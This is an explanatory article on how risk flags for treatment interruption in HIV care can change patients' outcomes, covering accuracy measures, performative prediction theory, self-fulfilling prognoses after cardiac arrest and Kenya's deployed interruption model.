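# How clinical risk flags change the care and outcomes of the people they flag: evidence from HIV treatment

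## Risk flags and staying in HIV treatment

A risk flag is a mark, score or list entry that shows clinic staff which patients a statistical model or simple rule rates as likely to have a bad outcome. In HIV care, that outcome is usually that the patient stops coming. People with HIV take antiretroviral therapy (ART), a daily medicine that controls the virus, for the rest of their lives, so they must keep returning to a clinic or pick-up point. Researchers call attending visits and collecting medicine on schedule "retention in care". When a patient is late for a visit or collection by more than a set period, commonly 28 days, the programme counts a treatment interruption.

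Suppose a woman of 23 has been on ART for four months at a South African clinic and came late to her last two appointments. When the nurse opens her record, he sees "high risk of interruption" beside her name. He might ask what made her late and look for a way around it, scold her, or do nothing because the waiting room is full. How he treats her may shape what she thinks of the clinic. Next year an analyst will use the record of this visit and what followed to judge the model or train a new one. The prediction itself is modest. *Triaging Clients at Risk of Disengagement from HIV Care* (Maskew, Parrott and colleagues, 2025) looked at South African patients in their first six months on ART and found that 21% of visits by girls and young women with her history counted as interruptions.

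### From record to outcome

A risk flag starts with patient records. The main dataset that Maskew and colleagues used contained the scheduled and attended visits, laboratory results, treatment history, age and sex of more than 460,000 patients. A model uses the records to score each visit by how likely the patient is to miss the next one by more than 28 days. Thresholds then divide the scores into groups. Maskew and colleagues coloured the lowest-scoring half of visits green, the next 40% yellow and the top 10% red. The colour becomes a flag once staff can see it. Staff act on the flag or ignore it, and the patient then returns on time or does not. The clinic records that outcome, and later scores draw on it. A clinic that uses a prediction may therefore change the predicted outcome, an effect theorists call performative prediction.

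Maskew and colleagues scored and colour-coded visits that had already taken place, so no nurse saw a red flag or decided how to respond to one. Their results bear on how well a model sorts visits, but not on what happens when people use the flags.

Programmes tend to introduce a risk flag and the response to it together. The Retain6 Project's *Retain6 Risk Triaging Workshop* (2023), which reports on an online meeting that researchers from Boston University and their partners held about predicting who will leave care, treats them as separate steps. The organisers wrote that identifying risk has little value without follow-up, though assessing risk with a patient might itself do some good. Participants added that the same score may call for quite different responses, depending on what produced it. For example, a patient who lives far from the clinic and a patient who has told nobody about her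 HIV could both be flagged as high risk, but extra counselling sessions would mean more travel for the first. One participant remarked that some people at high risk want less attention from the clinic.

When a clinic flags patients and counsels them, and their attendance improves, the counselling may account for all of the improvement. The flag determines who gets counselling, and may also change how staff see patients.

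### Why programmes want a warning

The usual sign that ART is working is viral suppression, a level of HIV in the blood below a set threshold. *Durability of HIV viral suppression in South Africa* (Lauren, Bor and colleagues, 2026) relates these levels to the risk of sexual transmission. A person with fewer than 200 copies of the virus per millilitre cannot transmit HIV sexually, while the risk is almost zero from 200 to 999 copies and elevated from 1,000 upwards. The study followed 3.6 million people in the public programme who had reached fewer than 200 copies. Of those with another test about a year later, 91% were still under 200 copies and 96% were under 1,000. But one person in five had no test in that period, and laboratory records cannot show whether those people had left care, died, moved away or stayed in care without being tested. ART keeps working well in people who continue to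 take it, but the programme has difficulty keeping people in treatment.

The share of patients who leave care depends heavily on how leaving is defined. *Trends in advanced HIV disease, treatment interruption, and viraemia in KwaZulu-Natal* (Mbeje, Gounder and colleagues, 2026) counted an interruption only after more than 90 days, and found that 11.3% of patients at 116 clinics had one in the year to June 2023. *Supporting re-engagement with HIV services after treatment interruption in South Africa* (2024) cites 25% over two years for breaks of six months or more. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 11% in the main dataset of Maskew and colleagues, which is a share of visits and uses the 28-day limit. All of these counts include many people who come back, and patients often move in and out of care several times.

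Breaks in HIV care are harmful. *Care interruptions and mortality among adults in Europe and North America* (2024) covers 89,197 people who started ART between 2004 and 2019. People who had a gap in care of a year or more then had 1.72 times the hazard of death (the death rate at a given moment) of people without such a gap, adjusted for clinical and demographic differences. Some of this excess may come from whatever kept people away, such as depression or drug use, rather than from the missed medicine. The comparison also leaves out everyone who never returned to care.

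Estimates for whole countries come from simulations and vary widely. *Identifying gaps in the HIV treatment cascade in Africa* (Bansi-Matharu, Moolla and colleagues, 2025) compared several established models of the epidemic. The models attributed between 27.6% and 58.9% of South Africa's new infections in 2024 to people who had interrupted treatment. The range was 8.4% to 20.1% in Malawi and 4.7% to 21.5% in Zimbabwe. A companion study, *HIV diagnosis and treatment status in individuals dying from HIV* (Bansi-Matharu, Citron and colleagues, 2026), estimated that the same group accounted for 23% to 74% of South Africa's HIV deaths in 2025. These ranges are too wide to show precisely how many infections or deaths better retention would prevent. But even the lowest estimates for South Africa are large, which is why so much of the work on prediction comes from there.

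Programmes already respond to interruption, mostly by tracing. *Who does tracing work for?* (Marri, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine. The clinic notices a missed visit and puts the patient on a list, and a nurse or lay worker phones or sends a text. If nobody answers, and there is fuel and staff time, someone may visit the home. Clinics should phone within 24 hours under Kenyan guidelines, start tracing from the seventh day under South African guidelines, and start after two weeks under Malawian guidelines. Published return rates among people traced range from 31% to 96%. In one Tanzanian study that Marri and colleagues cite, staff looked for 2,626 patients who were more than 90 days late. They traced 31%, of whom about three-quarters returned. They could not contact another 32%, while 19% had relocated, 11% had transferred to another clinic and 7% had died. Bringing each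 patient back cost about as much as a year of treatment.

Tracing can still help. The review behind *Future directions for HIV service delivery research* (2021) found that 58% of people who had left care were willing to return when asked, and that programmes to re-engage them did better than standard care. But tracing can start only after someone misses a visit, and by then their phone number may no longer work. Maskew and colleagues argue that a warning before the missed visit would let clinics help people while they are still at the clinic, and would spare staff from spending the same effort on the many patients who don't need it.

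That argument has a limitation, which they acknowledge. Models predict better when their data include a patient's earlier treatment interruptions, so the warning is most reliable for people who have already left treatment once. The records contain much less information about people just starting treatment, whom an early warning would help most.

### What accuracy means

This example uses ten invented patients to define the usual measures of accuracy. A model predicts each patient's risk of interrupting treatment, and the clinic flags everyone whose predicted risk is 30% or higher.

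| Patient | Predicted risk | Flag | Interrupted treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 50% | Yes | No |
| C | 45% | Yes | No |
| D | 35% | Yes | Yes |
| E | 30% | Yes | No |
| F | 25% | No | No |
| G | 20% | No | Yes |
| H | 15% | No | No |
| I | 10% | No | No |
| J | 5% | No | No |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the clinic flagged. Three patients interrupted treatment and two of them, A and D, had flags, so sensitivity is 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had the outcome. Two of the five flagged patients interrupted treatment, so it is 40%.

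Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, regardless of the threshold. We measure it by pairing each patient who interrupted treatment with each who did not, which gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The patient who interrupted had the higher predicted risk in 15 of them, so the AUC is 15/21, or 0.71. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", after a graph that gives the same number.) An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

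Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. The ten risks in the table add up to 300%, or three expected interruptions, and three occurred. A stricter test is whether about 10 in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome, but this requires far more than ten patients.

A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If every number in the risk column were halved, the order would stay the same and the AUC would still be 0.71, but the predicted risks would add up to one and a half interruptions when three occurred, and only patient A would clear the threshold. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British heart disease risk models with almost identical AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20%, the first model, which was well calibrated, would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the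 second, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

The main South African model was less accurate than the heart models. On 1.4 million test visits, Maskew and colleagues report an AUC of 0.688, a sensitivity of 61% and a positive predictive value of 18%. Of every 1,000 visits, about 105 lead to an interruption. The model flags 360 visits, of which 64 lead to an interruption and 296 do not. A clinic could flag only the red group, in which 26% of visits led to an interruption, compared with 13% in yellow and 6% in green, but it would then miss about three-quarters of all interruptions. Even in the red group, nearly three in four patients return without a 28-day gap, so a nurse who reads "high risk" as "will default" will be wrong about most of the patients flagged.

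Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on what clinics do when a patient is flagged. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of ovarian tumours, where surgeons who operate when the risk of cancer is at least 10% accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer they treat. In HIV treatment, a friendly phone call is almost no burden to a patient who would have come anyway, but monthly visits instead of quarterly ones mean more travel for her and perhaps lost wages. An AUC can't determine whether the false alarms are acceptable, and Van Calster, Collins and colleagues warn against citing good discrimination and calibration as proof that a model is fit to guide decisions.

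### What a flag might do to the person

Some of the possible harms of a risk flag come from stigma, the devaluing of a person for a trait or a label. Enacted stigma is what others do to the patient, such as when a relative avoids her or a clerk makes her wait until last. Anticipated stigma is her expectation of such treatment, whether or not it has ever happened. Internalised stigma is her own acceptance of the low opinion, so that she feels ashamed or thinks she deserves less. A flag in an HIV clinic could contribute to any of these, and it could add the label of unreliable patient to someone already labelled as having HIV.

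There is reason to think that this would matter for attendance. Kolobova, Danchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The burden of HIV-related stigma on clinical and quality of life outcomes*, found that 8 of 11 studies linked higher stigma to lower engagement or retention in HIV care. The evidence is thinner than the tally suggests. Nearly all of those studies measured stigma and attendance at a single point in time, so they can't show which came first, and most took place in the United States. They also measured stigma about HIV, which may or may not behave like stigma about a risk score. (Several of the authors work for ViiV Healthcare, which makes HIV medicines.)

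A flag may bring a patient help, bring her worse treatment, or change nothing, and people at the Retain6 Project's workshop gave reasons to expect each. Health workers who had tried a paper scorecard in South Africa said it improved their conversations with patients, and some patients were glad that someone had asked about their difficulties. Other participants feared that staff would use scores to pick out "bad patients" and punish them, which could drive them away. Others pointed out that South African staff often ask the standard tuberculosis symptom questions poorly or do not act on the answers, though these questions are far simpler than any retention model.

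These are anecdotes, and we can't decide between them from attendance records alone. If the 23-year-old woman comes back on time, the nurse may have helped her, or she may have been one of the four in five who would have come anyway. To find out whether flagging helps, a clinic would have to compare flagged patients with similar patients whom nobody flagged. The workshop's participants wanted to judge success by retention at one year and by viral suppression, at scale and outside a research study, yet they recommended continuous quality improvement over a trial with an evaluation at the end. That would help a clinic refine its scorecard, but without a comparison group it wouldn't show whether the scorecard had kept anyone in treatment.

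## How a prediction can change its own outcome

Long before hospitals had risk models, economists worried that predictions could change their own outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that nobody could reliably forecast an economy, because any authoritative forecast would change what people did. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. If R(p) is the outcome after someone announces the prediction p, then the prediction comes true when R(p) = p. They showed that at least one such prediction exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

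A clinic can easily break that condition. Suppose that 40% of a group of patients will miss their next visit if nobody contacts them, and 20% will miss it if a nurse phones first. The nurse phones everyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more. If the model predicts 40%, she phones and 20% miss the visit, but if it predicts 20%, she doesn't phone and 40% miss it. Every prediction is wrong, however good the data, because the prediction determines whether she phones.

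### Models that shape their own data

Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in 2020 and named it performative prediction. Standard theory assumes a fixed population, whose data have the same distribution, D, whichever model is used. Training sets the model's parameters, written θ (theta), such as how much a late visit adds to a patient's score. A loss function gives a penalty for each wrong prediction, and Risk(θ, D) is the average penalty when model θ makes predictions on data from D. ("Risk" here means the model's error, not a patient's chance of a bad outcome.) Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model in use and wrote it as D(θ).

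Performative risk is the error of a model on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

There are then two senses in which a model can be the best one. A performatively stable model, θₛ, has the lowest error of any model on the data that θₛ produces:

Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ

A performatively optimal model, θₒ, has the lowest performative risk, with each model judged on its own data:

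Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

An invented example with the same patients shows the difference between the two. The clinic's effort now rises smoothly with the predicted risk, so the share who miss the visit is 40% minus half the prediction. The model predicts a single risk for the whole group. Its loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, counting a missed visit as 1 and attendance as 0. An analyst first trains it on patients who received no support, and it predicts 40%. The clinic acts on that prediction, and 20% miss the visit. The retrained model predicts 20%, so support falls and 30% miss it. The next predictions are 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and they eventually settle at 26.7%. The model is then stable, because 26.7% of patients miss the visit when it predicts 26.7%.

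The optimal model predicts that 32.5% of patients will miss the visit, but only 23.75% do. Its average loss is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.189 compared with 0.196. This is because the higher prediction leads to more support, so fewer patients miss the visit, and outcomes are easier to predict in a group where most people attend. The clinic would prefer a different prediction because, on these assumptions, predicting 80% would bring missed visits down to zero. That prediction would be very inaccurate, though, with a loss of 0.64.

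Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can achieve low error. It can fit people as they are (learning) or make them easier to predict (steering). Steering need not benefit the people steered. Suppose patients always did what the model predicted, so that R(p) = p. Predicting that everyone will miss the visit and predicting that everyone will attend would then both be optimal, with zero error. A prediction of 50% would be perfectly calibrated but have the largest possible error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it causes, even within many subgroups, and still have the highest performative risk.

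Retraining doesn't always settle as neatly as it did in the example. The theorem that Perdomo and colleagues proved has three conditions:

- The loss curves upwards in the parameters by at least a fixed amount, γ, everywhere, so it has a single lowest point.
- A change in the data changes the slope of that curve by at most β times as much.
- A change in the parameters shifts the distribution of the data by at most ε times as much. (They measure the shift by how far, on average, one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.)

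If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges on a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by εβ/γ or less. In the example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so each round halves the distance. If any condition fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed. A clinic that phones everyone with a predicted risk above 30% fails the third condition, because a tiny change in a prediction near that threshold can change the outcome a lot. Retraining may then swing back and forth indefinitely.

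The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. This is a strong assumption for a clinic, where a patient may still remember in June that a nurse scolded them in March.

A clinic can test whether its model is stable by training a new model on its own records, collected under the current model, and checking whether the new one does better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never provide evidence against it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that optimality is much harder to check, because it requires knowing how every other model would have performed on the data that model itself would have produced. A clinic could therefore establish that its model is stable without learning whether another model, or no model,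 would have served patients better.

### Changed outcomes and changed features

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) distinguishes two ways the distribution D(θ) can change. Here X is a person's features, the information the model is given about them, and Y is the outcome. A prediction may change P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome for people with given features. The paper's example is a lender who charges higher interest to people with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. A prediction may also change P(X), the mix of features in the population. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books because a model that predicts a student's success uses the number of books in the home.

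In HIV care, a risk flag could change a patient's outcome or the features used to predict it. If a nurse phones a flagged patient and the patient then keeps an appointment she would have missed, her outcome has changed but her record up to that day has not. If patients learn that the clinic flags people who live far away, some may give a relative's address in town, which would change their features without shortening their journey.

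Theorists call the first kind outcome performativity. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes it with a function p\*(x, ŷ), the probability of the outcome for a person with features x who receives the prediction ŷ. The definition excludes, by design, people who change their features to get a better score. Kehrenberg and colleagues illustrate outcome performativity with American school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate and then give those students extra help. The districts want the prediction to affect the outcome, and HIV programmes usually want the same.

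For one patient, the effect of a flag is p\*(x, flag) − p\*(x, no flag). The clinic sees only one of these two terms. If the model always gives the same flag to the same record, the clinic also has no unflagged patient with the same record to compare her with. The difference includes the effects of everything that happens between the flag and the missed visit, such as what the nurse says and how the patient reacts.

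Writing the problem this way is useful in practice because, as *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* points out, p\* implies a best decision rule for any loss. The loss could therefore be the number of missed visits, with no reward for accuracy. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses the same function and calls it "Nature". But nobody knows p\* in advance, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a clinic could learn it.

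Outcomes and features are also harder to separate in HIV care than in the theory. A late visit is an outcome when it happens, then becomes a feature the next time the model scores that patient. A flag that changes attendance this month will therefore change the model's inputs next month.

### A thousand flagged and unflagged patients

In an invented example, a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Each flagged patient has a 40% chance of missing their next visit, and each unflagged patient has a 10% chance, a wider gap than in the South African data. If staff ignore the flags, the flagged patients' risk stays at 40%. If staff phone them and help them get to the clinic, their risk halves to 20%. If staff treat them as unreliable and discourage some of them from coming back, their risk rises to 60%. The unflagged patients get the same care in all three cases.

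| | Staff ignore flags | Calls help | Worse treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, missed visit | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Flagged, attended | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged, missed visit | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Not flagged, attended | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| **All missed visits** | **130** | **110** | **150** |
| Pairs of one who missed and one who attended | 113,100 | 97,900 | 127,500 |
| Pairs where only the one who missed had a flag | 32,400 | 16,200 | 48,600 |
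| Tied pairs (both flagged or neither) | 75,300 | 74,500 | 75,300 |
| **AUC** | **0.62** | **0.55** | **0.68** |

If staff ignore the flags, there are 130 × 870 = 113,100 pairs of one patient who missed the visit and one who attended. In 40 × 810 = 32,400 of them, only the patient who missed the visit had a flag, so the flag ranked the pair correctly. In another 75,300 pairs, both patients or neither had a flag, and each of these ties counts as half a correct ranking. The AUC is (32,400 + 37,650) ÷ 113,100, or 0.62.

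The AUC falls to 0.55 when the calls prevent 20 missed visits and rises to 0.68 when the worse treatment causes 20 extra ones. Likewise, the positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20% when staff help and rises to 60% when they do harm. An evaluator who had only these accuracy figures would close the helpful programme and keep the harmful one. If the calls had led every flagged patient to attend, the AUC would have been 0.45, which is worse than chance.

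The AUC measures how far apart the high-risk group is from everyone else, so it falls when the high-risk group is helped and rises when that group is harmed.

### Harmful models that still look accurate

The example is one case of a more general result by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They consider a model that sorts patients into two groups by a single yes-or-no feature, where the treatment and outcome are also yes-or-no. Before using the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The share of patients in each group stays the same, and the outcome is neither certain nor impossible in either group.

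Doctors used to give both groups the same care, but they have now changed it for one group only. The other group's results stay the same, so any change in the AUC comes from the group whose care changed. If that group already had worse results and the new care worsens them further, the gap between the groups widens and the AUC rises.

This can happen in two ways. Doctors who once gave everyone a useful treatment may withdraw it from patients with a poor prognosis. Or doctors may start giving high-risk patients a harmful treatment that no one received before, as in the last column of the table. In both cases van Amsterdam and colleagues call the model harmful and self-fulfilling. They define a self-fulfilling model as one whose AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it.

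They illustrate the first with a hypothetical case of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour grows, and correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital keeps treating people who gain little and stops treating those who would have gained most. The untreated patients now die even sooner, which makes the model's predictions look better than before. In practice, doctors do use a prognostic score in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

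The second is less likely with an approved medicine, because regulators usually ask for trials showing that it helps on average. Nobody has to run such a trial before a nurse in an HIV clinic responds to a risk flag by scolding the patient or asking her to come every month instead of every three.

A model that predicts accurately on historical records can still do harm. Whether it does depends on how the treatment affects the patients whose care changes, and the AUC on historical data doesn't measure that. In simulations by Van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between patients. In some of these simulations, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

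A falling AUC can't be read as good news without knowing what staff did before the flag was introduced. Suppose the clinic in the example used to phone all 1,000 patients, and the calls kept missed visits to 20% in the high-risk group and 5% among the rest. To save time, a manager has staff phone only the 100 flagged patients. The other 900 go back to a 10% risk, so missed visits rise from 65 to 110 and the AUC falls from 0.61 to 0.55. The clinic's new records are identical to those in the "Calls help" column, but here the flag led to 45 more missed visits, whereas in the original example it prevented 20. A falling AUC can also mean only that the model works poorly on new patients.

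Calibration can also mislead as a test of a deployed model. Suppose a model was calibrated on old records, where it predicted that 40% of flagged patients would miss their visits and 40% did. If it is still calibrated after staff start acting on it, 40% of flagged patients are still missing their visits, so either staff gave them the same care as before or the new care made no difference to attendance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this holds for every group in their setting, and conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. In the 1,000-patient example, the calls help, so the model predicts twice as many missed visits among flagged patients as occur.

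This result doesn't apply to a model retrained to match what happens once staff act on its predictions. The stable model that predicts 26.7% is calibrated in use, but its prediction would have been far too low for the old records, which date from when nobody supported the patients. The theorem also concerns only averages within each group. In a clinic, many different patients share a score, and if calls bring back ten of them and drive away ten others, the model stays calibrated even though the flag has affected twenty people.

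The assumptions fit HIV care only loosely. Clinics already phone, trace and counsel only some patients, so the earlier policy was not the same for everyone, and a new flag could change care for several groups at once. Real models also use many features and produce a range of scores. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to later work and advise against judging new models by whether the AUC rises or falls. They would rather randomise which caregivers see the predictions and compare their patients' outcomes. But relaxing the assumptions makes accuracy harder to interpret. They also criticise American and European regulators for centring their guidance on monitoring medical AI on predictive performance, and that criticism doesn't depend on the simple setting.

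### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

Prognosis after cardiac arrest is the strongest medical case of a prediction that can cause its own outcome. After doctors restart a patient's heart, the patient may remain in a coma because the brain went without oxygen. If the doctors expect no meaningful recovery, they and the family may agree to withdraw life support, and the patient then almost always dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old man whose doctors and family make that decision after several days of tests. The decision may be reasonable, but once a patient has died, nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

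*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* sets out four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction: someone finds it credible, someone acts on it, the outcome is sensitive to that action, and the predicted outcome occurs. A poor prognosis that leads doctors to withdraw life support can meet all four almost perfectly. If a hospital withdrew life support from 100 patients with poor prognoses, 10 of whom would otherwise have recovered, all 100 would die, and the prognoses would appear 100% accurate when their true accuracy was 90%.

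The same work distinguishes transformative predictions, which change the outcome, from operative ones, which change only how it comes about. If Hans would have died anyway, his prognosis was operative, because it changed only how and when he died. To tell which kind a prognosis was, we need to know what would have happened if treatment had continued, and researchers have tried to estimate that in three ways.

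The first is to look at places where doctors rarely withdraw life support. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support because of expected brain damage, at least 72 hours after cardiac arrest. They matched these patients with similar ones in South Korea and Italy who had stayed on life support. Of the 497, 303 had at least two of the signs of a poor outcome listed in European guidelines. Among the matched Korean and Italian patients, 202 had at least two signs, and none of them was living independently six months later, so the true rate of good recovery in this group is unlikely to be above about 2%.

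Still, the withdrawals did affect survival in this group. Every matched patient whose doctors withdrew support died, while 15% of the Korean and 25% of the Italian patients survived with severe disability. The study counts both death and severe disability as a "poor outcome", so by its definition the prognosis came true either way. A family that sees a large difference between death and severe disability would say the decision changed the outcome.

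The results are more troubling for patients with fewer than two signs, whose prognosis was unclear. In the matched comparison covering all levels of prognosis, 55 of 298 Korean patients (18%) and 43 of 166 Italian patients (26%) had a good outcome, compared with at most one of the patients whose doctors had withdrawn support. No one with two or more signs recovered well, so all of these recoveries were among patients with an unclear prognosis. In an exploratory analysis, Lagebrant and colleagues estimated that up to 18% of such patients might have recovered well with continued treatment.

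That figure depends on how well the patients were matched. Doctors at the bedside may have noticed something that the study's variables didn't capture, and the trials mostly enrolled people whose arrests had a cardiac cause, unlike the Korean and Italian registries. Across all eligible patients, matched groups from the two kinds of hospital had almost the same rate of good outcomes, 31% to 32%, which seems to conflict with the figure. But 18% of the patients with an unclear prognosis would be roughly 35 of the 2,768 eligible trial patients, or about one in a hundred, and this comparison could easily miss a difference that small.

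A second approach is to follow patients whose doctors kept treating them. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) studied 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after the arrest. They excluded anyone whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. A third of the patients had a good outcome after a year. Single warning signs in the first week sometimes wrongly predicted a poor outcome. Doctors tested the reflexes of 29 patients that week who later had a good outcome, and 5 of them lacked the normal pupil and corneal reflexes. One patient with two warning signs in the first week also recovered, and both signs had gone by the second week. None of the 16 patients who still had two or more warning signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

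A group of sixteen is small, and its result alone would be compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 20%. But it agrees with the results from the larger Korean and Italian groups, so it is hard to argue that when several tests agree, doctors merely create the poor outcomes they predict. Goetze and colleagues also compared the patients they had excluded with those they followed. The excluded patients' test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who did poorly despite continued care, and quite unlike those of patients who recovered. This makes it less likely that doctors in these hospitals withdrew care too early, though they knew the test results, which may have influenced later care.

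The third approach is to ask experts. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review the cases of 1,431 patients at one American centre. These patients had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts independently estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 64% of cases, and all of them did in 16%.

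The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a case counted if just one expert in a group of four put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, and the median estimate was below 1%. At a threshold of 10%, at least one expert saw a chance of recovery in 14% of cases, and all the experts did in only 18 of the 1,431. The estimates may also be biased, because the experts knew that the patients had died and had trained in hospitals where a poor prognosis usually led to death. When the researchers mixed in 30 cases of patients who had recovered, the experts recognised them, but nobody can check their estimates for the uncertain cases. Elmer and colleagues show that the assumptions matter a great deal, since 26% of all patients at the centre had a good outcome, but the figure would be 86% if every patient among the uncertain deaths would otherwise have recovered.

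These studies suggest that when several tests agree and doctors wait, a poor prognosis is seldom self-fulfilling by preventing a good recovery. When the tests are unclear, acting on the prognosis probably prevents some people from recovering well, but estimates of how many rely on imperfect matching or experts' guesses.

A statistical model could make such mistakes more uniform. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers a scarce blood-oxygenating machine only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on past patients might put people who have had stem-cell transplants below that line. Their survival may get worse without the machine, and nobody will notice if the technology improves enough to save them, because no one like them receives it. A model retrained on those deaths would learn from outcomes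 that its own predictions had helped to cause. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also raises this danger.

An HIV clinic can detect some mistaken flags, because a flagged patient may return on time regardless of the flag and how the nurse responds to it, and the clinic records her return. But if a flagged patient stays away because the nurse scolded her, her record looks the same as that of a patient who would have stayed away anyway, and both count as correct predictions.

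## How HIV programmes turn patient records into flags

In Kenya, nurses can see a patient's predicted risk of interrupting treatment in the patient's electronic record. A health ministry presentation, *Mitigation of HIV Treatment Interruption Using Machine Learning, Kenya* (Nyagah, 2025), reports that about 1.3 million people in the country are in HIV care and roughly 300,000 are missing appointments. Palladium Kenya's *Enhancing HIV Treatment Continuity* (2023) describes a national programme, with risk flags among its tools, in 40 of Kenya's 47 counties, though Maskew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no programme had successfully scaled up a model for predicting treatment interruption nationally.

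### From the visit to the score

Clinic staff enter each visit in the electronic record. The software turns the patient's national ID number into a health identifier, so that analysts can recognise the same person at two clinics. Encrypted copies of the records go to a national data warehouse, which removes duplicates and joins each person's visits into one history. By the end of 2020 the warehouse held records from 1,810 facilities on 1.93 million people who had ever started ART, according to *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on routine HIV care*. Joining the records matters for prediction because a patient who changes clinics without telling the first one would otherwise look as if they had stopped treatment.

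The developers trained the model on data like these. Nyagah lists programme and survey data as inputs but doesn't name the variables. KenyaHMIS's *SOP* (2023), a guide for clinicians and data clerks, describes two places where the trained model can run. The warehouse can calculate the scores, which a clerk then brings to the clinic's computer by clicking a button. Or the clinic's own software can calculate them for everyone currently on treatment, which is useful where the internet is unreliable. Either way, someone has to request new scores, so a score last updated a month ago doesn't reflect last week's visit.

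The calculation can also slow a clinic's server so much that the whole record system becomes hard to use. KenyaHMIS's *Setup IIT ML Model on Docker* (2026) explains how to avoid this by running the interruption model as a separate program. The developers were therefore still maintaining the model in March 2026. It is part of software now named TaifaCare(K), which also has a second model that predicts a person's risk of HIV.

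### From the score to a package of care

The score appears on the patient's clinical page, just below the basic information, and staff can open a chart of how it has changed over time. They can also download a spreadsheet of all high-risk patients. Managers can group the scores by area. In Turkana county, 21% of patients in Turkana South were at high risk, compared with 11% in Turkana North.

Each risk band has its own package of care. Staff should discuss with high-risk patients which appointments suit them, and offer to let them collect their medicine early, send someone they trust to collect it, or collect it at a nearby facility. These patients get a reminder the evening before each visit, a case manager who follows up with them, and at least three sessions of treatment education. They may also be able to get their medicine through community delivery or a community pharmacy. These options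 are part of differentiated service delivery, which fits visit frequency, pick-up place and support to different groups of patients. Medium-risk patients get reminders, a case manager and at least one education session, and low-risk patients get standard care.

The nurse can't tell from the band which parts of the package would suit a particular patient. Maskew and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also tried sorting patients into recognisable profiles. One profile was people who lived with at most one other person and more than 20 minutes from the clinic. In data from two South African trials, 15% of their visits were followed by an interruption, compared with 10% for punctual patients who didn't live alone. The difference is modest, but it suggests that a closer pick-up point might help.

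### Three months of Kenyan predictions

Nyagah compared the model's predictions with what happened at appointments from July to September 2024.

| Risk band | Appointments | Interruptions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 280,196 | 22,511 | 8.03% |
| Medium | 280,196 | 7,246 | 2.59% |
| Low | 560,392 | 5,617 | 1.00% |
| **All** | **1,120,784** | **35,374** | **3.16%** |

The high band is the quarter of appointments with the highest scores, and it contained about 64% of the interruptions. If we predict interruptions only from whether an appointment is in the high band, and count pairs as in the earlier examples, the AUC is 0.73. This is somewhat better than the main South African model, which flagged 36% of visits and caught 61% of interruptions.

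Still, about 92% of high-risk appointments (257,685) were not followed by an interruption. Much of this is because the high-risk band is so large. Even if the model had placed all 35,374 interruptions in it, only 12.6% of its appointments would have been followed by one.

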